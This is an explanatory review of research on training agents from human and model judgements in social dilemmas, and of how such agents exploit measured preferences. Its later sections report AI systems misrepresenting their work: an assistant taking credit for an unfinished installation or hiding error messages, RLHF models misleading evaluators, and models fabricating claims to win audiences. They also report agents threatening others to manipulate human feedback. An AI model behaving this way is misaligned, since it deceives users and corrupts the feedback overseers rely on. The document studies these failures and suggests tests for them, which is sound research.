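After a conversation, a language model scores how well the agent achieved its goal. Then GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and gives each of the agent's utterances a share of the credit between 0 and 1. If $G$ is the score for the conversation and $A_t$ is the share for utterance $t$, the reward is

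$$r_t=G\cdot A_t.$$

An utterance with a share of 0.8 therefore gets a reward of 7.2 in a conversation that scored 9, and 2.4 in one that scored 3. Yu and colleagues repeat this for the other qualities that Sotopia measures, such as maintaining the relationship, seeking knowledge and following social rules. They rescale the rewards for each quality to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average.

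The rescaling formula does not specify whether the lowest and highest values come from one conversation or from the whole dataset. If they came from one conversation, $G$ would cancel out, and the best remark in a failed negotiation would get the same reward as the best remark in a successful one.

GPT-4o can judge an utterance by how the conversation later turned out, but an agent in training needs rewards before the conversation ends. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict each utterance's reward from the conversation so far. They first taught the agent to imitate conversations between GPT models, then trained it on the predicted rewards. It scored 7.17 for achieving its goals on a hard set of tasks and 8.31 on the full set, which they report as better than earlier methods. Different families of language models largely agreed on how to divide credit among utterances,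 with rank correlations above 0.7. That agreement makes the labels more reproducible, but the models may share the same mistakes.

Since the main score concerns the agent's private goal, it roughly measures whether the agent got what it wanted. Training on the judge's scores should discourage an agent from giving in to a selfish partner, but it can also encourage the agent to become selfish itself. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better result. A judge that gives credit for progress towards the goal would reward such a claim, unless the scores for relationships and social rules outweighed that credit.

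### Learning from punishment

Agents can also learn from the judgements they make of one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent see whenever one agent punished another. Each agent learned a classifier that sorted observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and had a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproved of. The agents otherwise learned separately. The classifier serves much the same purpose as a reward model, with punishments as its labels.

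Punishment can remove the gain from defecting. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.6 by withholding a coin, so a fine of more than 0.6 per coin makes contributing the better choice. If punishing takes time or money, each player prefers to leave it to someone else. The built-in motivation gives agents a reason to punish anyway.

A defector would have trouble exploiting a group that consistently punished defection. However, the labels don't guarantee that the behaviour the group disapproves of is harmful. If the agents started fining generous players, newcomers would learn to fine them too. Vinitsky and colleagues found that shared norms emerged, and examined when these norms helped the group. Human opinions would affect this process only if people did some of the punishing.

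### Inferring concern for others from behaviour

If nobody provides labels, a designer can try to work out from people's behaviour how much they care about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent $i$ in a group of $n$ acts on the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k.$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, and $\lambda_i$ is its level of altruism. A selfish agent has $\lambda_i=0$. An agent with $\lambda_i=1$ gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ gains when the others do badly.

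The two parts are hard to separate by watching a single group. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague who enjoys making soup. The cook may like passing onions or may want to please the colleague. Pairing the cook with someone who dislikes making soup would help, because a cook who only wanted to please would stop.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that changing groups in this way can make it possible to work out the agents' altruism levels exactly from their behaviour, and each agent's own reward apart from a constant. This works if the researchers see every agent in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough. One extra agent and three groups can provide all the necessary pairings. The proof assumes that agents play an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen.

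Their practical method drops that assumption. It estimates the policies each group was following, then looks for rewards that make those policies nearly stable. They tested it on random three-player games and on a version of Overcooked in which three chefs worked in pairs. In the table, random guessing would give an error of 1. MAMQL is an earlier method for inferring rewards in games. The last column measures how far the result for a simulated human-like chef differed from its result with an ideal partner.

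| Method | Altruism error, random games | Altruism error, Overcooked | Error in the chef's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| New method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

Each method received the same total number of recordings, so using several groups helped even though there were fewer recordings of each. The size of the benefit depends on the method. In the random games, another of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with several.

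The Overcooked test also shows why separating the two parts matters. The recorded chefs were all selfish or slightly hostile, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. One chef was then replaced with an artificial partner set to a new level of altruism. Partners that used rewards inferred from several groups became more helpful as the level rose. With rewards from MAMQL, a higher level didn't help the other chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what that chef wanted.

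All the recorded behaviour came from simulated agents that followed the assumed formula. Real people may not follow it, because it gives an agent the same level of altruism towards everyone. A person who returns favours would look generous in one group and hostile in another. The human players in Clean Up, who cooperated only when they could identify each other, may well have been returning favours.

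A fixed level of altruism also leaves an agent open to exploitation. In the public goods game, an agent with a high enough $\lambda$ contributes regardless of what the others do, so a defector would benefit from its contributions indefinitely. The designer has to choose $\lambda$ for the artificial partner, because people's behaviour can show how altruistic they are but not how altruistic they want their agents to be.

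### Does preference tuning survive selfish training?

Language models can also be the players. Developers have already trained many of them on human preferences, which may be one reason they often cooperate at first. When Piche and colleagues trained models on the models' own payoffs, all of them ended up playing greedily, though they came to play that way differently.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers called the moves A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. All the models started with average rewards above the greedy level, then drifted down to it. In the two games about dividing items, Alibaba's Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play.

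A larger penalty for moving away from the starting models might have preserved more of the early cooperation. The training method can include this penalty, but the listed settings give it a weight of 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.001 in the other games.

Models that are not being trained can be exploited too. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in the coin-valuing game, where players first exchange messages. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by misstating which player valued the coins more. The researchers did only one run because using the OpenAI model was expensive.

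As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. It uses each player's advantage, which is how much better things went for that player after an action than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and the sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far.

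Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The expression equals 0.8 when the sum is 1, so the agent learns to help, and −2.8 when the sum is −1, so it learns to refuse. The rule therefore teaches agents to reciprocate both good and bad treatment.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. As in Game A above, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player earns 9 points, only 1 less than it would get by always defecting. The defector earns 14, but would have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. In the game where players divided items without talking, the agents reached about 86% of the full benefit of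 cooperation. A single defection in that game could make them defect from then on, so a mistake might lose much of that benefit.

In the game with messages, the agents cooperated with each other and with cooperators, and almost always defected against defectors. The researchers then trained new selfish agents against fixed copies of them. The new agents learned to cooperate, because exploiting the fixed agents did not earn them more reward. This is a stronger test than playing against a ready-made defector, since the new agents could search for a weakness. But the original agents had learned to maximise the joint payoff in only six of the eight training runs, and the test used only those six.

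The experiments also had only two players, so an agent could punish a defector by withdrawing its own cooperation. In the four-player public goods game, withholding a coin hurts the other contributors as much as the defector, so reciprocity requires some way to target particular players. People did not judge the agents' play in these experiments either. The payoffs and the formula determined what the agents learned, and human preferences were used only to train the agents' starting models.

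### Hand-written social preferences

The usual alternative is to write a concern for others directly into the reward. Examples are the inequity-averse agents from 2018 and the altruism and fairness formula from Wei and colleagues. In Harvest, the altruism and fairness agents learned slowly but kept improving. The inequity-averse agents reached a similar peak early in training and then got worse, so the newer formula helped more by sustaining cooperation than by raising its peak.

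Both formulas use the other agents' rewards, which real agents often can't see. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies what it has learned to the others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The estimates go into an existing formula, such as inequity aversion or benevolence (rewarding an agent when the others do well).

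The method worked about as well as access to the true rewards in Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to open a door for others. In Harvest, the best version doubled the group's total reward compared with selfish learners, but agents that saw the true rewards got a higher total.

In Clean Up, five benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced 1,530 apples, the highest total among the main results, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates produced about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also had a forecast of how well each agent would do next, so they didn't treat a cleaner as poor when apples were about to grow for it. When agents could see only part of the map, the forecast became misleading and their cooperation collapsed.

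Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that want different things. Two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, and the others couldn't tell this by watching them. Total production stayed similar to that of agents with access to the true rewards, and the poorest agent was better off. But neither kind of agent gave more apples to those who valued them more.

As in the 2018 work, the researchers supplied the values by choosing the formulas and tuning their weights. In the main experiments, all the agents in a group had the same kind of social preference, so the results don't directly measure what a selfish newcomer could gain. It could probably gain a lot, since the richest benevolent agent in Clean Up already ate a third of the apples while doing almost no cleaning. Inequity-averse agents have a reason to resist by firing at whoever is ahead. But in Harvest, agents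 with a strong aversion to falling behind and access to the true rewards either fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting, for a group total of −1,935. The self-referenced version avoided this with a weaker penalty for being behind, which also gave its agents less reason to punish a defector.

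## How agents exploit the measured preference

A score fitted to people's answers rarely matches their wishes exactly, and training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that scores higher than it should. Preference exploitation means raising the measured preference without giving those people what they wanted. It is the equivalent of reward hacking for rewards and rules learned from people, and an agent can do it without intending to deceive anyone.

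The voting model for the investment game, for example, ignores the coins that players keep. If a player with an endowment of 2 contributes one more coin and gets one back, the predicted chance of a vote for the rule rises from 50% to 67%, although the player is no richer.

To show exploitation, we need evidence that training pushed behaviour towards the model's errors, so that the measured preference rose more than the real one. A wrong prediction is not enough, because a model can also be wrong about rules that nobody has trained.

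### What a vote costs

The voting model of Koster and colleagues scores a rule by a player's payout relative to their endowment, so a coin affects a poor player's vote more than a rich player's. Each point of score changes the log-odds of a vote for the rule by 1.4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a vote for the rule divided by the chance of a vote against it. The table shows the effect of one extra coin on a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either rule.

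| Player's endowment | Change in score | Change in log-odds | New chance of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 53.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 58.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 66.8% |

Moving one coin from a player with 10 coins to a player with 2 changes their scores by −0.1 and +0.5, and their log-odds of voting for the rule by −0.14 and +0.70. The richer player's chance of voting for it falls from 50% to 46.5%, while the poorer player's rises from 50% to 66.8%. The expected number of votes for the rule therefore rises by 0.13, even though the transfer creates no coins.

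These gains add up quickly. Suppose a group with endowments of [10, 2, 2, 2] contributes everything for ten rounds, so the fund pays out 256 coins in total. If a rule copies its rival but moves six coins from the head player to the tail players, two to each, its predicted vote share is 68%, even though it has moved just over 2% of the payouts. Taking more coins from the head player also has less effect on their vote as they become unlikely to support the rule. At the start, losing a coin lowers their chance of voting for it by 3.5 percentage points, but once that chance has fallen to 5%, losing another lowers it by only 0.6 points.

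The tail players' votes become harder to win when the head player stops contributing. Each coin the head player withholds removes 1.6 coins from the fund. If taking one coin from the head player to give to the tail players leads the head player to contribute 0.625 fewer coins, the fund shrinks by one coin, which is as much as the tail players gained. In simulations with endowments of [10, 2, 2, 2], Koster and colleagues found that the liberal egalitarian rule was already optimal, so their network had little room to win votes by giving the tail players more. The rule trained on rational players neglected the head player and lost to the one trained on human data.

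Favouring poor players is exploitation only if the model exaggerates how much they care about each coin, and it probably does, at least somewhat. In real votes against two of the rivals, payouts in coins also helped predict how players voted, which suggests that a 2-coin player's vote is less than five times as sensitive to each coin as a 10-coin player's.

Koster and colleagues tried other slopes, but that doesn't test this difference in how many coins it takes to win a vote, because the ratio stays at five to one whatever the slope is. A better check would be to train rules on several voting models, including one based on players' final earnings, and keep a rule only if it does well under all of them. The designer should also count head and tail players' votes separately. If real tail players support a rule less than the model predicted, the model has probably overestimated how easily coins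 win them over.

### Predicted and actual votes

Koster and colleagues also had the virtual players vote between the final learned rule and its rivals. Each table cell gives the learned rule's predicted vote share, followed by its vote share among real people.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 2, 2, 2] | 60.5%, 56.8% | 60.6%, 62.2% | 51.3%, 43.5% |
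| [10, 4, 4, 4] | 61.7%, 70.3% | 54.6%, 66.7% | 51.0%, 51.8% |
| [10, 6, 6, 6] | 64.4%, 62.8% | 53.0%, 58.3% | 51.6%, 58.2% |
| [10, 8, 8, 8] | 64.2%, 68.8% | 52.3%, 57.5% | 51.5%, 51.1% |
| [10, 10, 10, 10] | 67.5%, 70.7% | 52.1%, 59.8% | 51.9%, 64.5% |

The simulation correctly predicted that the learned rule would beat each rival overall, but its predictions were off by about 5.5 percentage points on average. When the rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, the predictions hardly varied with the endowments, while people's support for the learned rule ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

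Some of these gaps are due to chance. Each of the two largest comparisons has 372 votes, so the standard error would be about 2.6 points if everyone voted independently, and 5.2 if the four players in a group always voted alike. Chance is unlikely to explain the 12.6-point gap at equal endowments, even in the second case. The gap of nearly 8 points at [10, 2, 2, 2] is less certain, because it is only 1.5 standard errors if groups always vote alike.

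If training had exploited the simulated voters, their predictions would probably be too high. Simply choosing the candidate with the highest prediction can cause this. Suppose ten rules would each win 50% of real votes, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rule with the highest prediction would appear to win about 58% on average. Training compares far more than ten possibilities, so it can select for errors more strongly.

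Yet people gave the learned rule more votes than predicted in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest error, in the equal-endowment comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, therefore looks like an underestimate of how much people would like the learned rule. With endowments of [10, 2, 2, 2], the learned rule was predicted to win narrowly but apparently lost. Exploitation would produce this kind of result, but ordinary model error could too.

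The error could come from the virtual players' contributions or from their votes. If the voting formula predicted real people's votes correctly when given their actual payouts, the error would lie in the simulated contributions. A related analysis by Koster and colleagues suggests that at least part of it came from the voting formula. People favoured the learned rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules by more than their payouts and the group's contributions could explain. Their answers to questions asked after the vote accounted for some of this extra preference.

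Researchers could separate exploitation from ordinary error by saving the rule at several stages of training and having new people vote on each version against the same rival. If the predicted vote share rose from 50% to 60% while the real share stayed at 50%, the gap would have grown with training, which is evidence of exploitation. A constant gap would suggest the model was wrong from the start. The published votes cover only the final rule, so they can't distinguish between the two.

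Refitting the simulated players to data from new games also helps, provided the data include both contributions and votes. Refitting is useful even without exploitation, because people's behaviour can shift as the rule changes.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Real judges can be mistaken too, especially if they don't see everything an agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who compares what two trajectories look like and fills in the rest by guessing. Let $G(s)$ be the true return of trajectory $s$, and $O(s)$ what the judge sees of it. The judge's belief $B$ gives a probability to each trajectory that could have looked that way. If the designer treats the answers as judgements of the full trajectory, training recovers, apart from a constant,

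$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}[G(s')].$$

This is the return the judge expects from what is visible. A trajectory's overestimation error is $E^+=\max(0,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$, and its underestimation error is $E^-=\max(0,G-G_{\text{obs}})$.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy has a larger average overestimation error than the reference policy and looks at least as good to the judge. In overjustification, it has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return, because it gives up something of value to look better to the judge.

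They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The reason is that

$$G_{\text{obs}}=G+E^+-E^-.$$

A policy with a lower $G$ can look as good as the best one only if its $E^+$ is higher or its $E^-$ is lower. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the judge.

In one example, an AI assistant has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. The judge sees only a log. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. The assistant can instead request a full log, which proves that the installation worked but gives the user unwanted text to read.

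Compared with stopping, a quiet success is worth 5 and a failure −1, and failures always appear in the log. Suppose a success with a full log is worth 4 and installations succeed 80% of the time. The last two columns show how each choice scores with a judge who is 70% or 30% sure that NumPy is installed after seeing the ambiguous log.

| Assistant's choice | True value | Score if judge is 70% sure | Score if judge is 30% sure |
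|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Install quietly | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Install with full log | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A quiet installation serves the user best. With the more trusting judge, the assistant learns to stop after installing Python and take credit for work it hasn't done, which is deceptive inflation. With the more doubtful judge, it learns to produce the full log, which is overjustification. No level of trust makes the quiet installation score highest, because stopping looks just as good as a quiet success and can't fail.

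In another example from the same paper, the assistant can suppress error messages. The penalty is 5 for a visible failure and $5+r$ for a hidden one, because the user can't fix a problem without knowing about it. Hiding failures raises the assistant's score unless the judge suspects a hidden failure with a probability above $5/(5+r)$. If hiding a failure doubles the penalty, that threshold is 50%. But a judge this suspicious also distrusts an assistant that sensibly stopped, so the assistant may learn to attempt an installation that isn't worth the risk.

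The same problem could arise in a social dilemma such as Clean Up, where a judge who sees only one part of the river might reward agents that clean there and neglect the rest, or that keep cleaning there when picking apples would be more useful. Lang and colleagues studied a single agent, and they didn't train agents on real people's judgements.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a related problem in experiments with people. After researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4% in a question-answering task, depending on the reward used, and by 14.3% in a programming task, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators also approved more wrong answers, often with high confidence. Models trained on a better reward gave more correct answers and misled people much less often, so the imperfect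 reward was probably to blame. The experiments involved no social dilemma, but they provide more direct evidence of preference exploitation than the investment game does, because the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

A designer can test whether agents exploit a judge's limited view by showing a second judge the full record of some episodes and comparing the two judges' answers. If seeing the full record lowers the scores of trained agents more than those of untrained agents, the trained agents have probably learned to do this.

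Lang and colleagues also show that a learning method can sometimes correct for what the judge couldn't see. In the NumPy example, other comparisons establish the values of failing and of stopping. If the designer also knows that the judge is 70% sure of a quiet success, the designer can infer from the ambiguous log's score of 3.5 that a success is worth 5. In cases like this, a small error in the assumed belief leads to only a small error in the recovered returns.

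The correction fails in the example with suppressed error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so the judge's answers depend only on the average value of the two cases. If the judge thinks both are equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other leaves every answer unchanged. The learned reward could then favour hiding errors. Even where the correction works in theory, Lang and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify a real person's beliefs. It may be easier to keep a log that the agent can't alter.

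### Competing for approval

Agents can also exploit judges when they compete for their choice. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote competing messages for a simulated audience in three tasks:

- In sales, they wrote pitches from descriptions of electronics on Amazon.
- In elections, they wrote campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates.
- On social media, they wrote posts about news articles.

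El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 20 audience members with different biographies. Each read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material.

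After training with text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of comparisons with its untrained version in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. GPT-4o, which had access to the source material, checked 1,024 messages per task for harmful behaviour. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
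|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by 28.9%. The largest relative increase was for disinformation in Qwen's posts, which rose by 188.6%, from about 17 of 1,024 posts to 49.

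The abstract's headline figures are misleading because two of its comparisons combine results from different training runs. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% increase with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same training run.

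The harmful messages also can't account for most of the gains in sales or on social media. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its share of sales rose by 5.9. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, these pitches would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. By the same calculation, disinformation in Qwen's posts accounts for at most 3.1 points of its 7.5-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as a more appealing style. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales also rose while its win rate hardly changed, so more harm wasn't always accompanied by more success.

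The clearest cases of exploitation are messages with false details. One model's message described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article gave at least 78. Like the judge who saw only the installation log, the simulated audience couldn't check such claims. It saw the competing messages but not the source material, so it could reward a message for making a good impression even if the details were false.

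Other flagged messages don't necessarily fit the definition. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which some voters may want to hear. The check for disinformation flagged any number missing from the source, even if it was true. El and Zou compared each check with human judgements of 20 messages. Most checks agreed well with the human judgements, but the check for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten messages that people considered harmful.

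The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more comparisons. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in campaigns didn't change overall and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Disinformation in posts rose by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the original audience. Neither audience is clearly more realistic, since the example biographies for the original audience include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the demographic profiles combine characteristics at random.

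Real people took part only in a test of sales pitches. They chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports using a simulated audience to predict which pitches people prefer, but it doesn't show that people fell for false claims, since few pitches contained any. The reported p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if the 925 answers were independent, but they came from only 38 people.

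El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom. If a seller wins 56% of customers by exaggerating, a rival has a reason to do the same. Once both exaggerate equally, each gets half the customers again, but those customers have less reliable information. The experiment doesn't show this whole process, because it compared each trained model with its untrained version, not with rivals that kept adapting over repeated rounds.

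One remedy is to let the audience check claims against the source and penalise false ones. El and Zou suggest automatic checks during training but point out that no set of checks can cover every kind of harm. A model might also learn to avoid the phrases a check looks for. El and Zou think real users might discourage fabrication better than simulated ones because real users can draw on outside knowledge.

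### Changing what another agent learns

When several agents learn from people, one agent may benefit from changing the feedback that another receives. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates this with two teams that make vaccines. Each team has a person who knows what the team wants and an AI agent that must learn this from what people say. The person giving the feedback is under pressure from the other team's agent, unlike a strategic labeller, who misreports to influence the result.

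There are two types of vaccine, and team $j$'s reward is

$$R_j=\theta_jN_1+(1-\theta_j)N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers made of each type and $\theta_j$ is the weight the team gives to the first. The people say which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

Suppose the first team has $\theta=0.8$. To this team, 90 vaccines of the first type are worth 72 and 90 of the second type are worth 18. The first team's agent therefore gains if the other team's agent learns to make the first type. It can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the other team's human cooperates. That person's best response is to give in and withhold honest feedback, so the other agent has nothing reliable to learn from.

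Ward and colleagues propose giving agents a shared value prior, an assumption that people want similar things. An agent can then learn about its own human's preferences from what the other team's human says, so it has a reason to listen instead of interfering. In the vaccine game, this works if the agents assume that the two values of $\theta$ differ by less than $1/18$.

This threshold follows from the numbers of vaccines. A batch of 90 of the first type is worth more than 50 of each only if $90\theta>50$, or $\theta>5/9$. If the two people prefer different types, one value of $\theta$ is above $1/2$ and the other is below. If the two values differ by less than $1/18$, both lie between $4/9$ and $5/9$, so making 50 of each is best for both teams. An agent that interferes with the other person's answer would lose this information.

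The assumption can also be wrong. If the teams' values are actually 0.9 and 0.1, the first team's agent would make 50 of each, worth 50 to its team, whereas making 90 of the first type would be worth 81. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this risk and several others. An agent might value influencing someone more than learning from them, or it might interrogate them to extract as much information as possible. Threats can also be informative, because whether someone gives in reveals something about their preferences.

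Ward (2022) also discussed the proposal in an informal post with the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the remedy is temporary at best, because once an agent has learned what its own human wants, it has no reason to keep listening to the other person and can start manipulating them. Shah was also wary of adding a possibly false assumption, particularly for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed that this was a problem and wasn't sure whether to endorse the assumption. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by treating people's preferences as changing over time.

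Shah's objection seems right for the vaccine game, where the other person's answer is useful only until the agent knows its own team's $\theta$. If preferences changed over time, the agent would have a continuing reason to listen, but it would still have to value new information more than the benefit from manipulation.

Ward also proves that manipulation can make preferences impossible to learn. If a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and chooses that behaviour independently of what they want, an observer can learn nothing about their preferences from what they do. Even the possibility of manipulation makes a person's answers less informative if the observer can't tell whether that person is acting freely.

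These results are theoretical, since Ward and colleagues didn't train agents to play the game. In a real system, a sign of manipulation would be people answering differently when another team's agent could contact them or see their answers. A designer could test for this by collecting some answers in private, before the other agents act. Private answers would also make threats less effective, although an agent could still threaten to respond to what its rival eventually did.

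### Testing for exploitation

A test should use people whose answers played no part in training. Koster and colleagues recruited new players for their elections and tried to exclude earlier participants, but couldn't be certain that everyone was new. They set the number of participants in advance and didn't stop early when results looked good. In an additional check, players tried the libertarian rule after the equal split and before the rules they would vote on, and the learned rule was still more popular.

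A smaller expected margin requires more voters. Detecting a true vote share of 55% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance threshold, takes about 780 independent votes, or about 1,250 if votes within each group of four have a correlation of 0.2.

The rivals should include rules the agent did not face in training. In the voting study, the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules were new to the network, but both were weaker than the rule it trained against, so beating them is weak evidence about exploitation. In a harder test, another team would design a rule to beat the finished one, using a different voting model or none. If the finished rule depends on quirks of its own voting model, a rival designed without that model is more likely to expose them.

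The designer also needs to compare votes with what happened to the players. Useful measures include total earnings, inequality and how much the worst-off player earned, with separate figures for head and tail players. If the task involves factual claims, someone with access to the source should check their accuracy. If a rule gains votes but everyone earns less and earnings are no more equal, the players may value something the researchers didn't measure, but the designer should find out what before using the rule.

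Asking people to rate a rule's qualities can't replace these measures. In Koster and colleagues' experiments, players considered the learned rule more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one, which simply gave everyone an equal share. People may have given good ratings to whichever rule they liked. A more informative test would compare each player's earnings with their answer about which rule made them better off.

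Finally, the designer should ask for judgements again once the consequences are clear. Koster and colleagues' players voted before the last four rounds, so a second vote at the end could show whether they still liked the rule. Someone who bought a watch case would judge the sales pitch differently after learning what the case was made of. In longer games, researchers could show people the full record or invite them back after a week. Half the participants should give only the later judgement, so that an earlier answer doesn't influence it. Researchers should also report how many people came back under each rule, because dissatisfied people may be less willing to return.
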